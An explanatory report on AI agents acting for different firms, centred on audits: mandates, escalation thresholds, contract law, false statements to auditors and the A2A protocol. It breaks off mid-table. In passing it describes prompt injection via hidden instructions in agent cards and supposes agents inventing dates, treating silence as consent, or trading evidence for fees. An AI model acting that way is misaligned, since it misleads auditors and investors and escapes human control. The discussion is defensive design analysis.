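# Negotiation between AI agents acting for different firms, with the audit as the main case

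## What auditors and clients exchange, and where AI agents now come in

An AI agent is a system built on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools and sending messages. An agent told to find the delivery note for an invoice might search the shipping system, open three files, reject two and email the warehouse about the third. An agent's principal is the firm or person it acts for. If a manufacturer deployed that agent, the manufacturer is the principal, regardless of which company built the model.

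Most AI agents in business so far work inside one firm. In a newer arrangement, one firm's agent deals with a counterpart agent, which acts for another firm. The two exchange questions and answers and sometimes dispute a point, while people at both firms look at the results. Purchasing and sales are natural uses for this. The company audit is the clearest case in which a large firm has begun to try it, but it is an awkward one because the auditor's job is to doubt what the client supplies.

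### What an audit is for and who pays for it

A company's managers write its accounts, and the people who use them (shareholders, lenders, would-be investors) mostly cannot look at the books themselves. The Center for Audit Quality (2021), a US body that represents audit firms, says audits are needed because investors decide where to put money based on what management tells them, and management knows more than they do. Facts relevant to a deal that only one side knows are called private information. For example, a finance director who has just heard that the company's largest customer is leaving has private information when she meets the bank about a loan.

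In an audit, an independent accounting firm examines an organisation's accounts and gives a published opinion on them. In *Checks and Balances*, Hodge (2019) describes audits as a long-standing legal requirement for large organisations, particularly in developed countries.

The company under audit pays the fee, while outsiders rely on the opinion. This gives the auditor a reason to please the client, and much of the profession's rulebook exists to limit that incentive. Auditor independence requires the auditor to be free, in fact and in appearance, of interests that could bias its judgement. PCAOB's *Earning Investor Confidence*, a 2017 speech from the US regulator of public-company auditors, describes a conflict between the auditor's duty to shareholders to be sceptical and the audit firm's wish to sell consulting to the same client. In larger organisations, the board's audit committee oversees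 the auditor and monitors its objectivity. EBSCO's *Audit Services* discusses that role in the context of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law that followed the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

### One year's audit

A hypothetical maker of commercial ovens has sales of £200 million, a pre-tax profit of £10 million and a financial year that ends on 31 December.

In the autumn, the company and the audit firm agree the scope of the work, the timetable and the fee. The auditors then consider where the accounts are most likely to contain misstatements, which are differences between what the accounts show and what the accounting rules require. For example, the company might book a January sale in December. The auditors also set materiality, the size above which a misstatement could reasonably change the decisions of people who use the accounts. A common starting point is five per cent of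 pre-tax profit, which here gives £500,000, so a £2,000 error in the stationery account would fall far below it.

In January the auditors send the client's finance team a list of the records they want, such as bank statements, payroll files, customer contracts and a full download of the ledger. The list can run to hundreds of items, and someone at the client has to find each one.

Auditors then test the accounts by tracing entries back to source records (the original entries or documents behind a figure) to check whether the transactions happened and whether the company recorded them correctly. *In This Critical Part of Audits, the Accountant's Role Is Shrinking Fast* (Maurer, Wall Street Journal, 10 April 2026) describes how people have done this for years. They pulled a limited sample of items, copied the data into a spreadsheet, applied the auditing guidelines and marked each item as a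 pass or a fail. Auditors test payroll, expenses, cash and money owed by customers this way. For cash, they also write directly to the bank, because the bank has no stake in how healthy the client looks. The information they rely on to reach a conclusion about the accounts is called audit evidence, and they record what they did and found in working papers.

The auditors' tests lead to queries. Suppose the sample includes a £1.5 million invoice for ovens dated 29 December, but the delivery note is dated 6 January. The auditors ask why the sale was counted in the old year. The financial controller replies that the customer took ownership on signing. The auditors ask for the contract and find that ownership passed on delivery, so the sale belongs to the new year. The ovens cost £900,000 to make, so the accounts overstate profit by £600,000, which is above the threshold.

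The auditors propose a correction. The company may accept it, or it may respond with another document and a different reading of the contract. If it refuses the correction, auditing standards govern what follows. Once the open points are settled, a partner in the audit firm signs the opinion. In most years the opinion is what Hodge calls a clean bill of health. Otherwise the auditor qualifies it, telling readers of the accounts that something is wrong or that the auditor could not satisfy itself on some point.

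### Coordinating, exchanging evidence and bargaining

"Negotiation" covers three activities in that year's work, and an agent that is good at one may cause problems in another.

Coordinating means settling dates, file formats and who sends what to whom. For example, the auditors would like the ledger download on 10 January, the finance team can provide it on the 14th, and they agree on the 14th. Neither side has much to hide, either can easily give way, and mistakes waste time.

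Exchanging evidence also consists of requests and replies, but the auditor has far less room to give way. An auditor who needs 25 invoices and accepts 15 as a compromise has left ten untested, and the loss falls on investors who took no part in the conversation. The two sides still have plenty to discuss. For example, if a delivery note is missing, the client may offer an email from the customer instead. Whether the email is acceptable depends on how strong it is as evidence, and an agent that tries to meet the client half-way will get this wrong.

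Audit firms may soon be able to automate some of these exchanges without a client agent. In the Journal of Accountancy's *How AI is transforming the audit*, Jessie Kanter, a partner at the New York firm Citrin Cooperman, said a set of agents at her firm could soon check a client's cash balance. The agents would fill in a working paper from the client's ledger, send the confirmation form to the bank, compare the bank's reply with the working paper, and call in a person if the two disagree.

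The two sides bargain when their interests diverge and more than one outcome is possible, as with the fee. Each side has a reservation value, the worst terms it would accept before walking away. Suppose the audit firm would reject any fee below £350,000, and the oven maker would pay up to £420,000 before looking for another auditor. Any fee between these reservation values is better for both than no deal, and they are bargaining over how to divide the £70,000 difference. Each does better by learning the other's limit and concealing its own. If the client's limit were £330,000, no fee would be acceptable to both, but they might negotiate for weeks before finding out.

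Scope (which subsidiaries the auditors visit, for example) is partly open to this kind of bargaining, down to the minimum that auditing standards require. Disputed figures are the hard case, because other people rely on the accounts and the accounting rules limit what the figures can be, even if both sides would accept something else. An argument over how much of the customers' debt will go unpaid can still sound just like one over a price, with an offer, a counter-offer and a number in the middle.

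People negotiating audit fees already argue over whether AI should lower them. According to The Irish Times' *AI asked 'better questions' than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026), KPMG International, which has to hire an auditor of its own, negotiated a lower fee on the grounds that AI will make the work cheaper. KPMG's British firm declined to say whether its own clients would pay less. In Accounting Today's *EY leverages AI for audit* (2026), managers at EY (Ernst & Young), which with KPMG, Deloitte and PwC makes up the "Big Four" accounting networks, say that clients ask about savings but have not demanded fee cuts, and that clients' own use of AI makes their audits more complicated.

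In the same interview, Michel Porter, who leads EY's assurance analytics, estimated that AI speeds up the firm's assurance work by about 125% to 150%. He gave no method for the figure, which is an average across a very large firm. The audit firm knows how many hours a particular audit now takes, while the client can only guess. This private information affects fees, and it will matter more if prices become less closely tied to hours. EY's Paul Goodhew told Alkan, a journalist writing in August 2026 for the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA, that he expects this to happen, with pricing based on risk, complexity, value and technology.

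### What the audit firms use, pilot and promise

EY's system is the most widely used. On 7 April 2026, EY (2026) announced the worldwide roll-out of AI agents inside EY Canvas, the platform its auditors already use. The platform serves 130,000 staff and 160,000 audit engagements in more than 150 countries and territories, and processes over 1.4 trillion lines of journal entries a year. These figures measure the platform's reach, but the list of functions is a better guide to how much of any one audit an agent performs.

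The agents' functions at launch were fairly modest. According to Accounting Today's *EY embeds AI agents into audits*, they could assign tasks, request information, draft review notes, summarise what a team had documented on a given matter, and search accounting and auditing guidance. Within the year, EY expected to add two heavier functions, matching documents to external evidence and drafting standard working papers. In August, Alkan still listed the agents for gathering evidence and preparing working papers as due later in 2026. According to EY's announcement, the release embeds AI "in all phases of the audit" immediately, with support for every audit activity by 2028. Bloomberg Law's *EY Weaves Advanced AI Into Corporate Financial Audits Globally* (2026) more cautiously described the tools as reaching each step over two years, which fits the list of functions better.

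EY's agents can now initiate requests to clients, an item on the list that bears directly on dealings between firms. In the general release, though, the recipient is presumably still a person in the client's finance department who works through the requests.

The other large firms have agents at various stages. CPA Practice Advisor's *Deloitte Unveils Connected Agentic Intelligence in Deloitte Omnia* describes agents in Deloitte's audit platform that extract data, analyse evidence and draft preliminary conclusions for professionals to review. PwC told Alkan that it would have an end-to-end process with AI built in for audits of calendar year 2026. KPMG planned to pilot "orchestration agents", which choose and launch other agents, in the summer of 2026. Bloomberg Law's *KPMG to Test Advanced AI Agents in Next Phase for Audits* (2026) reported that these would first be used on the value of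 physical assets and the testing of revenue processes, and Maurer reported that KPMG meant to deploy them fully on certain tests in 2027. KPMG has also used more than 100 agents in a trial audit of a British listed company, alongside the real one. Some leaders at these firms told Maurer that agents would contribute 20% to 30% of a typical audit by 2029.

In every one of these systems the agents share a principal. When an orchestration agent at KPMG passes a job to a testing agent, both are working for KPMG, and neither has any reason to hold something back from the other. The EY pilot is different, and Maurer's account of it is short enough to give in full:

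1. EY's agents make a preliminary selection of data from the client's financial statements.
2. EY's agents issue requests for information to support the items they have selected.
3. The client's agents collect the supporting details.
4. The client's agents send those details to EY's agents.
5. EY's agents use the material to prepare working papers.
6. People review the working papers.

On a strict reading of Maurer's report, the auditor's half of the exchange was running in April and the client's half was still to come. EY's agents "are making" the selections and requests, while clients' agents "will" collect and send the support, and the two sets of agents "will soon be talking". Maurer names no client, gives no count of exchanges or errors, and doesn't say whether anyone at the client looks at the material before it goes out. The only human check described comes at the end, on the auditor's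 side.

In the oven maker's audit, EY's agent might pick out the large invoices from the last week of December and ask for proof of delivery. The client's agent would search the shipping system and return a delivery note for each. EY's agent would then compare the dates and write up the delivery that fell in January, and an auditor would read the result. The agents have nothing to negotiate unless a document is missing. In that case, the client's agent has to decide what to offer instead and EY's agent has to decide whether to accept it, and a person may first learn of either decision from a finished working paper. Maurer says the agents will talk "about audit testing procedures, among other things", which could cover such cases and perhaps others, but is weak evidence that anyone intends the agents to discuss fees or disputed figures.

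EY's own description is more tentative than the newspaper's. *Agentic AI*, an undated article on EY's website, says the model "opens the door" over time to agent-to-agent interaction, in which client and assurance systems would automatically exchange requests, updates and supporting evidence under human oversight. These exchanges are all coordination or evidence. Elsewhere, the article describes a different design, in which the auditor's system takes in the client's transactions daily, requests evidence from "client systems" and passes only unresolved items to the audit team. A client system could be a plain database that returns whatever an authorised user requests. The auditor would face a counterpart with interests to protect only if the client system were an agent with its own instructions about what to release.

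EY already uses agents that help auditors inside the firm and can start a request to a client. In April 2026 it was piloting an exchange with clients' agents, though at least half of that exchange was still described in the future tense. It has also announced agents to support every step of the audit, with a date of 2028. EY appears to have published no results from the pilot since April. The August articles by Alkan and Accounting Today both discuss EY's audit agents at some length, but neither mentions an exchange with a client's agent. The pilot may be continuing quietly, or it may have stalled.

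The only direct evidence on how an auditor's agent and a client's agent behave towards each other is one newspaper report and one company's forecast. No one has published measurements of speed, accuracy or outcome. Most experiments with agents acting for different principals involve buying and selling, where researchers can give each side a limit price and see what price they agree on. The results should apply reasonably well to audit fees, but less well to requests for evidence, where no price is at stake and a bad exchange harms someone outside it.

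Whether the pilot's design can spread depends a good deal on the clients, and basic agents are common among them. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) reports a survey of 1,754 senior leaders in business and government, in which 83% said their organisations use agents for lower-risk internal tasks such as searching for information and summarising documents. Those tasks are close to what step 3 of the pilot requires. Far fewer let agents commit the organisation to anything; 21% allow them to initiate financial transactions and 19% to sign and execute contracts. EY has an interest in the subject because it sells services for controlling AI. The figures cover agents in general, with no separate count for dealings with auditors.

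The state of clients' records may be a bigger obstacle than the availability of AI agents. In a survey cited by the Journal of Accountancy, audit firms named lack of access to client data among the top obstacles to adopting AI and other technology. PwC built its evidence-matching tool to handle whatever records clients provide. "The client may hand you a napkin!" Kyle Maryanski, a partner at the firm, told Accounting Today. Maurer reported that by April 2026 the tool could process 30 types of document, up from only basic PDFs six months earlier. Cath Burnet, KPMG's head of audit in Britain, told The Irish Times in November that few companies yet had data "clean" enough for AI agents to use, and that some might prefer not to have an AI-based audit.

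## What each firm's agent may settle, and who is bound by it

Before a firm lets its agent deal with another firm's agent, someone has to write the agent's mandate, which sets limits on what it may disclose, propose and agree to. Escalation means passing a matter from the agent to a named person for a decision. Firms have long set similar limits for employees. For example, a junior buyer may sign orders up to £10,000. But a junior buyer who gets a strange request will usually ask someone, whereas an agent may just answer it.

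Agents in British finance mostly don't settle anything themselves. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes an October survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. The FCA also plans a framework for agents that act in finance, which is due to cover delegated authority, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The framework concerns matters like payments and investments, so audit firms and their clients will have to write their own mandates for now.

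### Why a buyer's mandate won't do for an audit

The best-known negotiating agents work in purchasing. Walmart uses software from Pactum to bargain with suppliers its buyers have no time for. The buyer sets acceptable ranges in advance, such as a discount of 1% to 4% and payment within 30 to 60 days, and the software trades one term against another with a salesperson at the supplier. Remko Van Hoek and colleagues reported in Harvard Business Review (2022) that the software reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers in an early pilot, against a target of 20%. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone now run AI negotiators at scale and that the terms are binding, but that rules on what the agents may do lag behind their use.

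In purchasing, the share of negotiations that end in a deal is a reasonable measure of success, because both sides can walk away and the firm that set the agent's range bears the loss if the agent concedes too much. A purchasing agent's mandate can therefore consist largely of numbers.

In an audit, the loss from a bad agreement can fall on outsiders, such as a bank that lends against the accounts. The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984) that an auditor owes "ultimate allegiance" to the company's creditors and shareholders and to the investing public. IESBA, the international board that sets ethics rules for accountants, also says accountants have a responsibility to act in the public interest.

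These outsiders often can't enforce that duty themselves. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that auditors generally owe their duty of care to the company and its shareholders as a body, not to an investor who bought shares relying on the accounts. If the two agents agree to accept poor evidence, the person who loses money may have no claim against anyone.

Agreement between the agents does not by itself make an audit successful, and an audit in which they agreed on everything would be worth checking again. A better test is whether another auditor, given the source records, reaches the same conclusion.

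### Sorting the matters

A mandate can give an agent three levels of authority. The agent may settle a matter, committing its firm within set limits. It may only propose, in which case a named person must approve before the firm is bound. Or it may only pass the message and the relevant records to a person. Here is an illustration, not taken from any regulator, of how the oven maker and its auditor might divide the year's work.

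| Matter | Client's agent | Auditor's agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable | Settle | Settle | Both firms want a workable date, and a mistake costs a few days. |
| File format | Settle | Settle | A second file usually fixes a mistake. |
| Fee | Propose | Propose | Each side has a private limit, and too low a fee can squeeze the work. |
| Items selected for testing | Pass on | Propose, to the audit team only | A client that can influence or predict the sample can tidy it up. |
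| Sufficiency of evidence | Propose substitutes | Propose, to the audit team only | Outsiders bear the loss if the auditor accepts too little. |
| Correction of an error | Pass on | Propose | Managers are responsible for the accounts, and the auditor must judge what remains uncorrected. |
| Accounting estimate | Pass on | Pass on | The figure rests on managers' judgement about the future, which the auditor has to challenge. |
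| The opinion | Pass on | Pass on | A partner signs it and answers for it. |

Some of these limits are harder to keep to than they look. Suppose the agents agree on a spreadsheet for the ledger download, and the conversion drops the column that shows who posted each entry and when. Their choice of file format has then removed audit evidence. The mandate should therefore list the fields that every format must keep.

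A separate agent or a person needs to negotiate the fee. An agent with authority over both the fee and the evidence could trade one for the other, accepting 15 invoices instead of 25 in return for a better price. A general instruction to reach a good overall deal might be enough to cause this, even if neither firm asked for such a trade.

Maurer's account of the EY pilot doesn't mention an auditor approving the sample before the requests go out. If nobody does, the agents in effect decide what to ask for.

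### Writing the mandate

The table still leaves a lot for the agent to interpret. A usable clause for the oven maker's agent might read:

> When the auditor asks for proof of delivery, send the delivery note, invoice and signed contract for each sale named, not summaries of them. If there is no delivery note, say so and list what you did find. Pass to the financial controller any request for board papers, legal advice, staff records or an explanation, and any two documents whose dates conflict. If she has not replied within one working day, tell the auditor that the question is still pending, but do not answer it yourself.

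The last two sentences matter because people are slow to answer, and an agent with a goal to complete may otherwise treat the controller's silence as permission.

Written instructions to a language model are also weaker than access controls, because the model can misread them or a counterpart can persuade it to ignore them. If the agent's login can't open the payroll system, the agent can't disclose payroll data, whatever the other side writes. Firms should enforce as much of the mandate as they can through access controls, and use written instructions only for the rest.

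The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in Britain, describes the human role similarly in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026). The "human in the loop" of an agentic system may set the initial goal, supply information, and review actions or outputs at specific control points. Staff had roughly this role in KPMG's trial audit, where they set the agents' objectives, gave them background from earlier audits, checked their work periodically and challenged their conclusions. The Irish Times reported that in one area a person had to step in because an agent had failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents.

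It would be useful to know whether that agent raised the problem or a member of staff noticed it, because an agent can only escalate a problem it recognises. An agent that has misread a contract may not doubt its reading. A mandate therefore needs some triggers for escalation that don't depend on the agent's confidence, such as the type of document or the amount at stake.

### When a review pays for itself

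Setting a trigger by amount takes a short calculation. Suppose an agent gets 2% of its replies wrong, a review by a person costs £40, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors (which real reviewers may not manage). Reviewing 1,000 replies costs £40,000. The replies contain 20 errors and the reviewers catch 12 of them, so the review breaks even if each error caught would have cost £40,000 ÷ 12, or about £3,300. In general:

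break-even cost of an error = cost of a review ÷ (error rate × share of errors caught)

= £40 ÷ (0.02 × 0.60) ≈ £3,333

Review pays when an error would cost more than that. If the agent erred in only 0.5% of cases, the break-even cost would rise to about £13,300. If the agent's error rate stayed the same but the reviewers caught 30% of the errors instead of 60%, the break-even cost would double to about £6,700.

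In an audit, an error on one invoice can point to a misstatement much larger than the amount on that invoice. Suppose the auditors test 25 invoices out of 2,500 of similar size, so that each one tested stands for 100. If an agent passes a £3,000 invoice that belongs to the wrong year, it may have hidden evidence of misstatements of around £300,000. Under a rule that sent only invoices above £3,300 to a reviewer, the reviewer would not see this one.

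The firm that pays for the review also may not bear the whole loss from an error. If nine-tenths of that loss falls on lenders and investors, an audit firm that counts only its own share will start reviewing at about £33,000. Regulators therefore have good reason to care how firms set the threshold.

The 2% error rate is also an average. An agent might err in 0.5% of plain invoices and 10% of amended contracts, which would put the break-even cost for the contracts at about £670. And errors come in batches. An agent that reads 06/01 as 1 June will misdate every delivery note from the same warehouse, so checking a few cheap items at random can be worth much more than the break-even calculation suggests.

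Finally, the calculation assumes that errors are accidental. A client that learns the auditor's threshold can split a doubtful sale into several invoices that each fall below it. The auditor should therefore keep the threshold private, vary it, and review some items below it. Auditing standards assign the opinion and some other judgements to a person, so a person must make them whatever the cost.

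### Contracts that no one read

Suppose the audit firm's agent is allowed to propose a fee but not to agree to one, and the firm would turn down anything below £350,000. The client's agent offers £340,000 and the auditor's agent replies "Agreed". Does the firm have to do the audit for £340,000?

In the United States, an agreement between two firms' agents might bind the firms. Every state except New York has enacted the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' model *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, reproduced in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. The act was written for ordering systems that followed fixed rules, but its definition of an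 electronic agent covers any program that acts without a person's review.

Section 14 removes only the objection that no human being was involved, and does not make every exchange between agents a contract. New Jersey Statutes' *Rules applicable to automated transactions* (2001) includes the act's further rule that ordinary law determines the terms. The audit firm could still argue about whether "Agreed" was an acceptance, or whether the client knew that the agent had no authority to accept.

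UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) deals more directly with an agent that does something its owner didn't expect. UNCITRAL is the United Nations body for international trade law, and its model law binds no one until a country enacts it. The law covers contracts made with AI and transactions between machines (UN Information Service, 2024). Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for deciding whose action the system's action counts as. If they haven't, it is attributed to whoever uses the system to take such actions, and that person can't disown it merely because the outcome was unexpected. Broadly, Article 8 makes an exception when the user could not reasonably have expected the action and the other side knew or should have known that. The other side then can't rely on the action.

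A secret mandate therefore protects the firm poorly. The audit firm should tell the client which matters its agent cannot settle, without revealing the £350,000, and the two firms should put these limits in the engagement letter, the contract for the audit. One sentence would do: "No fee binds either firm until a partner and the chair of the audit committee have signed it."

The two firms can bind each other by contract to a fee or a delivery date, but a contract can't excuse the auditor from meeting the auditing standards. If their agents agree that 15 invoices are enough, the auditor still has to examine more when the standards require it.

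### False statements to an auditor

A buyer and a seller may withhold a lot of information from each other. A company dealing with its auditor has much less freedom, because the law punishes some false statements to auditors. Both the American and British provisions assume that a person made the statement.

The American one is Rule 13b2-2 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator. Under paragraph (a), a director or officer of a listed company may not, directly or indirectly, make or cause a materially false or misleading statement to an accountant in connection with a required audit. They also may not leave out a material fact needed to keep other statements from misleading. Paragraph (a) does not require that the director or officer knew the statement was false. Paragraph (b) forbids officers, directors and people acting under their direction to coerce, manipulate,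 mislead or fraudulently influence the auditor if they "knew or should have known" that succeeding could make the accounts materially misleading.

Section 501 of the UK Companies Act 2006 makes it a crime to "knowingly or recklessly" give an auditor information or an explanation that is misleading, false or deceptive in a material particular. The offence covers information the auditor is entitled to require under section 499, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison. English courts generally follow *R v G* (2003), in which the House of Lords held that a person is reckless if they are aware of a risk and unreasonably take it.

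Suppose the oven maker's agent tells the auditor's agent that the £1.5 million order left the warehouse on 29 December, when it actually left on 6 January. If the financial controller told the agent to give the earlier date, she has knowingly misled the auditor through software, much as she might have by email. If she knew from earlier tests that the agent sometimes invented dates and still let it answer unchecked, a prosecutor could argue that she was reckless. In the United States, the test results would help show that she should have known.

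The case is harder if the agent made up the date and nobody at the company had reason to suspect it. Section 501 would probably not apply, because no person knew of the falsehood or the risk. Paragraph (a) of the American rule might apply, because it doesn't mention knowledge, but the SEC would have to show that an officer caused the statement by putting the agent to work. No court appears to have decided whether putting an agent to work counts as causing its statements.

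The files the agent opened may also include a delivery note dated 6 January, which raises the question of whether the company knows what its agent has read. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced a related question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The claim of mistake depended on what the other side knew, and the majority looked at the knowledge of the person who had written that side's program. Their reasoning relied on the program being deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always gave the same result. The developer of a language model can't foresee what it will write about one order of ovens, so a court would learn more by asking what the manager who deployed the agent knew about how it tends to behave. Detailed logs would help. KPMG says its own system records agents' interactions with documents down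 to the character and the time, and a similar record at the client would show which files the agent had opened and whether a manager had looked at them.

These tests could give managers a reason not to read their agents' replies, since a controller who never reads them is less likely to know that one is false. Section 418 of Britain's Companies Act limits that advantage by requiring the directors' report to state that each director has taken the steps he or she ought to have taken to find relevant audit information and make sure the auditor has it. The FRC's latest review of company reporting also expects companies to keep effective oversight and control where they use AI in the reporting process, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Insights From The FRC Annual Review Of Corporate Reporting* (2026).

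A simpler protection is to treat records and explanations differently. The agent can send a delivery note without review. But when the auditor asks why the company counted a sale in December, a named employee should read the answer and adopt it as her own before the agent sends it, so that the auditor knows who is making the statement.

### Who answers for the auditor's agent

Responsibility is clearer on the auditor's side. Mark Babington, who heads regulatory standards at the FRC, said in its *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) that firms and Responsible Individuals are accountable for audit quality. A Responsible Individual is someone the firm authorises to sign audit opinions.

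Investors' and clients' lawyers are likely to take the same view. In *AI*, an article for the law firm DAC Beachcroft, Jones and Highley (2026) expect courts to apply the ordinary rules of professional negligence. They think an AI system's error alone is unlikely to give the auditor a defence or lower the standard of care. They also doubt that liability will shift to the technology company, which will have excluded it in its standard terms, though no case has yet tested this.

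If the FRC investigates a failed audit, Jones and Highley expect it to ask why the firm chose the tool, how it tested it, how far the team used it, who reviewed the output and why the team thought the results reliable. The firm could answer some of these questions with a dated mandate and a log of escalations, but those records would also show if it had set sensible limits and then ignored them.

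Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026) reports that in November the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board published the first of four guides on AI tools, none of which will create new requirements. The guide on how an audit team should use and oversee such tools is due in 2027.

### When the auditor's agent starts to advise

An auditor's agent may notice things in the client's records that have little to do with the accounts, such as a supplier that charges one factory more than another. Telling the client would be helpful but could compromise auditor independence. On 16 November 2026 the FRC published guidance on this problem. *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the guidance explains existing requirements and adds none. *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence* (Umesh, 2026)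 says the FRC wrote it because auditors had asked for help applying its ethical standard to particular cases.

The guidance covers insights that auditors pass to a client's managers or board, and technology that auditors let them use to produce insights themselves. The risk is greater when the work behind an insight was not part of the audit. The FRC identifies four threats:

- Management: the auditor's insights lead it, in effect, to take part in running the company.
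- Self-review: the auditor ends up checking the results of its own work.
- Self-interest: the auditor may appear to be showing off technology the client lacks in order to win more business.
- Familiarity: the auditor becomes too close to the client's managers.

The test is how the situation would look to an objective, reasonable and informed outsider. Wraight notes that an auditor who reports a weakness in internal controls to the board because an auditing standard requires it is not providing a separate service, and that the report poses no threat. The FRC also does not expect a formal written assessment of every insight.

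Frequency is one thing that could worry the outsider, especially when the insights have nothing to do with the audit. A partner might mention the overcharging supplier once, over lunch, but an agent in daily contact with the client's agent could easily send a dozen such observations a week. If the client's agent can also question the auditor's agent, the client arguably has the kind of access to technology that the guidance covers. The auditor's mandate should therefore limit its agent's outgoing messages to requests, receipts and questions about evidence. The agent should send any other observation to a member of the audit team, who can decide whether to share it.

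A client with no agent of its own might want to use one supplied by its auditor. The accountancy bodies' draft statement on AI ethics, summarised in ACCA's *AI-related risks in audit* (2026), gives the use of an AI system that a firm helped to design as an example of a self-review threat. Here the auditor's product would select which records to send, and the auditor would then have to judge whether the selection was honest and sound.

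## Requesting and handing over records between two firms' agents

Suppose both mandates are in place and the auditor's agent starts checking the oven maker's purchases. It asks the oven maker's agent for 40 supplier invoices above £10,000 from the year's purchase ledger, which lists what suppliers have billed the company. If an audit trainee emailed that request, an accounts clerk would probably ring with two or three questions. Agents can ask each other questions too, but the two firms are safer settling the answers first.

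### What A2A and MCP do

Two open standards, Agent2Agent (A2A) and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), could carry this exchange. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, explains that A2A covers how one agent hands work to another, while MCP covers how an agent uses a tool (Ghumare, 2026). The auditor's agent would send its request over A2A, which is designed for messages between agents from different organisations. The oven maker's agent would search its own ledger and document store through MCP, then return the files over A2A.

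Under A2A, the auditor's agent receives a description of the other agent, a task ID and progress reports, but it can't see which searches the other agent ran or which files it rejected. This helps both firms protect confidential information. However, an auditor often needs to know how the other side found a document, and has to ask for that separately.

Google released A2A in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. In August the standard moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). The Linux Foundation, which hosts the Agentic AI Foundation, reports more than 150 supporting organisations in *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). This figure counts all supporters, whether or not their agents deal with other firms' agents.

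Version 1.0 also changed the message format, so software written for the earlier version 0.3 can't read it on its own. MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* show that one commercial connector switched to version 1.0 only in August 2026. An audit firm with thousands of clients will probably encounter both versions for a while.

### Identifying the agent and its authority

The auditor's agent first fetches its counterpart's agent card, a file at a fixed address on the oven maker's website. The card names the agent, lists what it can do, and gives the address for messages and the method of logging in. An attacker could copy the card and change only the address for messages, so that the auditor's requests went to the attacker. A card's description can also contain hidden instructions for the model that reads it.

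Ghumare advises developers to check the digital signature on every card. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the holder of a particular key signed it, but it doesn't show that the key holder is the oven maker. The staff of two firms about to start an audit have already met, so the firms can easily solve this problem by writing each agent's address and signing key into the engagement letter and having the agents refuse all others.

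The oven maker has more to lose from a mistaken identity, because it is handing over the records. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the oven maker's agent to reject any request that lacks valid credentials. Normally, someone at the company must first register the auditor's agent in its login system. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from an open-source project that promotes its own identity software, points out that firms repeat this for every partner and every agent. EY's platform has 160,000 engagements, so this would require many registrations. A newer method lets an agent identify itself by a web address that its firm controls, where the other side can look up the agent's key. The method is still a draft, but the current version of MCP already recommends it.

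A valid login shows that the agent belongs to the audit firm, but it doesn't show whether the agent may ask for payroll files. Agents still have no standard way to prove whose authority they act on, according to *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) by DSR Corporation, a software company that works on digital credentials. The IETF (2026), which sets technical standards for the internet, hosts a working draft on the subject. For now, the firms have to write the permission themselves. For the audit, the permission might let the auditor's agent request only purchase invoices and ledger entries for the year to 31 December, and expire on 30 April.

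A2A lets an agent pause a task to ask for authorisation. The request passes up the chain of agents until it reaches someone who can decide. But AGNTCY explains that the standard does not specify what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it, and that an agent must not assume it extends to later messages about the same task.

In an audit, that chain can also lead to the wrong firm. It runs back towards whoever asked for the work, here the audit team, but the person who can release a restricted invoice is the oven maker's financial controller. The oven maker should therefore get her approval internally while its agent reports the task as still in progress.

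### Choosing the 40 invoices

If the auditor's agent asks simply for "40 invoices above £10,000", the oven maker's agent decides which ones to send. It might pick the 40 that are easiest to find, and those are likely to be the tidiest. The auditor therefore needs to make two requests. The first is for a list of every purchase above £10,000, with the number of entries and their total value. The auditor selects 40 from the list, and the second request names them by entry number. (Whether the list is complete is something the auditor has to check separately.)

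A language model shouldn't draw the sample, because another auditor might not be able to repeat its choice. In *Building a Future Digital Audit Workforce*, Willig and Schreyer (2026) of the Swiss Federal Audit Office suggest a way to leave such steps to ordinary software. Auditors have used computer-aided tests since about the 1960s. These tests can draw samples, pull entries from a ledger or flag payments that the same person entered and approved. An auditor normally has to choose each test, set it up, run it and carry the results over to the next one.

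Willig and Schreyer propose describing each test in a form an agent can read and offering it to the agent through MCP. Auditors would decide which tests to offer and when the agent may use them. The agent would choose among the approved tests, run them in a suitable order and return the results. The system could log every call. The agent should have access only to what its task requires.

In one illustration, an auditor asks an agent for suspicious entries in a single quarter. The agent calls an extraction tool that returns 15,420 entries, then an anomaly detector that cuts these to 127, then a risk assessment that leaves 23 for the auditor to examine. These numbers only illustrate the process. A real trial would also need to check how many of the 15,397 entries the tools set aside contained errors.

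The Swiss office has run only early experiments, and in the article's examples the audited body has no agent. The idea would still work well for the oven maker's invoices. A fixed sampling routine could draw the sample of 40 and record the random number it started from, so anyone with the same list could draw the same 40.

### Stating the request

A2A has no field for naming the operation that the sender wants. The receiving agent has to infer it from the content of the message. AGNTCY proposes an extension that would add such a field, but nobody has registered one yet. The content can be structured data as well as prose, so the two firms can agree on a form of their own:

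| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request number | PUR-014, first version |
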